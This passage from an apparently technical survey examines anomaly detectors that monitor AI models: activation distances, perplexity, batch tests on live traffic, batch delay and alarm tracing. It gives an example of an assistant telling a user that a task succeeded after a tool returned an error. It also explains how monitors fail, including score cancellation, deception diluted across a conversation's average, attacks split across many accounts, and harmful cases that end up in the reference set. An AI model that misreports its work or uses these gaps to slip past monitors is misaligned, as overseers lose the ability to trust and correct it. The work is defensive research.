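Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of their 32-billion-parameter guard model using principal component analysis. Familiar conversations lay roughly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies lay along the same line, so adding the Mahalanobis distance helped little. Insecure code and conversations with function calls lay far from the line, and adding the distance produced much larger relative gains for them.

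Relative gains can mislead when recall starts near zero. On this model, recall rose from 0% to 3.2% on insecure code and from 0% to 0.4% on hidden tool use, which both count as infinite relative gains. Recall on jailbreaks rose from 32.0% to 54.2%, a relative gain of only 69%. The monitor still missed nearly all of the failures that looked most unusual in the plot.

The weighted sum may be partly responsible. The original idea was to flag a conversation if it looks unsafe *or* unfamiliar, but when the scores are added, a very low guard model score can cancel out a high anomaly score. Suppose the threshold is 0 and the guard model gives a piece of insecure code a score of −6. If the anomaly score adds 5, the total is −1 and the code passes, even if no safe conversation has ever had an anomaly score that high. Separate thresholds would prevent this, but the two detectors would have to share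 the 1% of false alarms.

Tool deception is hard to detect with perplexity because perplexity is averaged over the whole conversation. A sycophantic reply is full of flattery, so many of its tokens are surprising. But if a tool returns an error and the assistant tells the user that it has created the playlist they asked for, nearly every token is ordinary, and the few surprising ones barely affect the average. The reply is deceptive because it contradicts the error message, and neither anomaly score directly measures that contradiction.

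Training can also remove useful information from activations. Feng and colleagues suggest that a guard model may stop representing differences that did not matter in its training data. A new kind of misbehaviour can then produce activations similar to those from familiar inputs.

### Repairing a benign shift

The Mahalanobis distance gained 1.7 points more average recall than perplexity, but it flagged nine times as many harmless Swahili conversations. For a service with users in many languages, the extra recall would usually not be worth the extra false alarms.

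Feng and colleagues then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference set for the Mahalanobis distance. The share of Swahili conversations flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%.

A simplified calculation suggests how so few examples can matter. Suppose the reference set has $N$ activations with variance 1 along some direction, and Swahili conversations lie $\delta$ standard deviations away along it. Adding $m$ of them raises the variance in that direction to about $1+m\delta^2/N$. The direction's contribution to the squared distance of a new Swahili conversation then becomes

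$$\frac{\delta^2}{1+m\delta^2/N} < \frac{N}{m}.$$

With 40,000 reference activations and 20 additions, the contribution to the squared distance can't exceed 2,000, however far away the Swahili conversations are. If $\delta$ is 100, this contribution falls from 10,000 to about 1,700. Feng and colleagues report that Mahalanobis distances typically range from 50 to 100, or 2,500 to 10,000 when squared, so adding 1,700 often leaves a conversation within the normal range.

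The extra variance also hides harmful conversations that differ from the reference set in the same direction. MOOD contains no harmful Swahili conversations, so we can't infer from the unchanged recall whether the repaired monitor would catch them.

### Shifts that nobody foresaw

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can easily remove such false alarms once they confirm that the conversations are harmless. This does not require predicting the shift, but someone has to notice it among the other alarms.

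Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and its monitor flags 1% of ordinary ones, or about 10,000. Harmless conversations in a new language then start to appear, and the monitor flags 98.4% of them. The table shows how many alarms a reviewer would have to read, in random order, to find 20 in the new language.

| New language's share of traffic | Extra false alarms a day | Alarms to read |
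|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,840 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 984 | 220 |
| 0.01% | 98 | 2,050 |

A common shift in the inputs is quick to find and repair. A rare one adds few alarms, so it causes the operator little trouble, but the people affected may have nearly every conversation delayed or blocked until someone notices. A large service may receive inputs in hundreds of rare languages, dialects and file formats. Grouping alarms with similar activations would help, because a reviewer could judge a whole group from a few examples.

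The Swahili shift was also unusually simple, since it consisted entirely of translations of familiar conversations. Twenty examples in one language probably indicate where other examples in that language will lie. But a new group of users might differ from the reference set in many directions at once, and 20 examples might cover only a few of them. Even for Swahili, the repaired monitor flagged conversations at over seven times the intended rate.

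The repair therefore seems likely to work for common, uniform shifts after an initial period of false alarms. The evidence doesn't show that it would work for many rare shifts at once. Chen and colleagues' calibrated detectors had a similar limitation.

### Testing batches of live traffic

*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (ICML 2026) applies a batch test to a language model's hidden states, or activations. Its abstract describes a calibrated test that adapts to the data and needs only an attack-free reference set. The test produces an anomaly score and a set of features that show where in activation space the attacks lie.

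The abstract reports significantly better detection than standard batch tests on a dataset called llama3-jailbreaks. It doesn't give statistical power, anomaly fractions or batch sizes, so the size of the improvement is unclear. It doesn't mention the tests from particle physics either, although SparKer also learns from an anomaly-free reference and shows where the excess is.

The jailbreaks formed two groups in nearly perpendicular directions, one of elaborately framed prompts and one of direct requests. The abstract presents this as evidence against the idea that a single direction governs refusal. However, the same two groups appeared in harmless data. If ordinary users began to write more elaborate prompts, the test might raise the same alarm as for an attack.

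Another batch test uses the text of queries instead of activations. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) presents a method for detecting customers who are trying to copy a model by collecting its answers. Their individual queries can look harmless, so the detector compares windows of traffic with past harmless queries. It represents each query by an embedding, a vector that summarises its meaning, and flags a window when the maximum mean discrepancy between the two sets of embeddings exceeds a threshold set on harmless queries alone. The paper reports high detection rates and almost no false alarms across 14 pairings of attack and normal queries.

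Grosso and colleagues also used text embeddings in an experiment with SparKer. They took batches of 1,000 lines from Dante's *Divine Comedy* and inserted lines generated by a Llama 3 model, at anomaly fractions of 2% to 20%. Harmful conversations on a large service may be thousands of times rarer than even the 2% fraction.

### Batch size and delay

The rarer the anomalies, the longer a batch test has to wait. By the earlier formula for a region with a share $q$ of normal activations, an excess of $z$ standard deviations at anomaly fraction $\varepsilon$ requires

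$$N=\frac{z^2 q}{\varepsilon^2}$$

conversations. Halving the anomaly fraction makes the wait four times as long. The table assumes a region with 1% of normal activations, an excess of 4 standard deviations and a million conversations a day.

| Anomaly fraction | Conversations needed | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 2 minutes |
| 0.1% | 160,000 | 4 hours |
| 0.01% | 16 million | 16 days |
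| 0.001% | 1.6 billion | Over 4 years |

The last row corresponds to 10 harmful conversations a day, as in the earlier discussion of precision. A batch test of all traffic is useless at that rate. The waits in the other rows are optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the operator knows which region to check and has an exact reference.

The best batch length depends on how the anomalies are spread over time. Suppose 200 anomalies arrive within one hour. An hourly batch has about 42,000 conversations, of which about 420 would normally fall in the region, so the excess is nearly 10 standard deviations. In a daily batch, the excess is only 2 standard deviations. If 200 anomalies are instead spread evenly over each day, the excess is 0.4 standard deviations in an hourly batch and 11 in a monthly batch. An operator who doesn't know how an attack will be timed can test several batch lengths,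 using a stricter threshold for each to allow for the extra tests.

Grouping traffic by user can sharply raise the fraction of anomalies in a batch. Suppose one user sends 500 queries, of which 100 fall in the region. In a mixed batch of 100,000 queries, this user raises the count in the region by about 3 standard deviations. In a batch of only that user's queries, we would expect 5 in the region but find 100. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* reports that its test worked on both user-level and mixed traffic.

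Testing each user separately, however, requires many calibration replicas. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% across 100,000 users, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of 0.0000005, which takes about two million replicas. A user can also easily evade separate tests by using many accounts.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) links related sessions to detect attacks spread across many accounts. It uses a language model as the judge instead of an activation detector, but its measure of delay would suit either. The measure counts the attacker's turns before the monitor flags a harmful one, so the delay is zero if the monitor blocks the first harmful turn. This count is more informative to an operator than hours because it reflects how much the attacker could do before detection. In simulated traffic, the linked monitor caught misuse earlier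 and more often than one that examined sessions separately, and most requests took almost no longer to process. According to the paper, linking sessions reduces the problem but does not solve it.

### Harmless differences between batches

Large batches make even tiny, harmless shifts detectable. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (2021) proposes testing whether a new sample is substantially worse than the reference, rather than just different. The test gives every case an outlier score and compares how common high scores are in the two samples.

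An operator could use this to ignore a change in the mix of familiar topics, because familiar conversations would still have low scores. It would not prevent a false alarm from the first Swahili conversations, which have high scores. It would also miss an excess of ordinary-looking activations in a small region, which is the kind of anomaly SparKer is designed to find.

### Tracing a batch alarm to conversations

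*Failing Loudly*, a study of tests for shifts in data, treats finding the responsible samples as a separate goal from detecting the shift. *Failing Loudly* (2018) suggests looking for samples that are over-represented in the new data. The function $f$ that the NPLM and SparKer fit makes this possible. If anomalies have only added to normal traffic, the probability that an activation at $x$ belongs to the excess is about

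$$1-e^{-f(x)}.$$

In the earlier example of a region that normally holds 20 activations and now holds 70, this probability is 71%, so a reviewer who reads ten of those conversations would expect about seven to be anomalous. A broad excess is much harder to trace. If a region normally holds 5,000 activations and now holds 5,300, the excess is over 4 standard deviations, but it accounts for only about one conversation in 18. The first dozen conversations a reviewer reads may all look normal even if the alarm is correct.

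SparKer builds $f$ from only a few kernels, so the operator can list the conversations nearest to each one. Training makes the kernels compete with each other, and in Grosso and colleagues' small simulations with two anomalies, this kept them from all converging on the stronger one. If a batch contains both a new language and an attack, different kernels may therefore detect them, and a reviewer could dismiss the language without dismissing the attack.

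Reviewers should also compare flagged conversations with those from the same region of the reference set. For example, a group of flagged programming questions might look innocent until reviewers notice that, unlike the reference questions, they all ask for code that runs on someone else's computer.

Reading the text works only if the text reveals the problem. When a model reaches a normal-looking answer through an abnormal process, as with the diamond in the vault, a reviewer may mark the conversation harmless. The operator would then add the conversation's activation to the reference set, making the detector less likely to flag similar cases.
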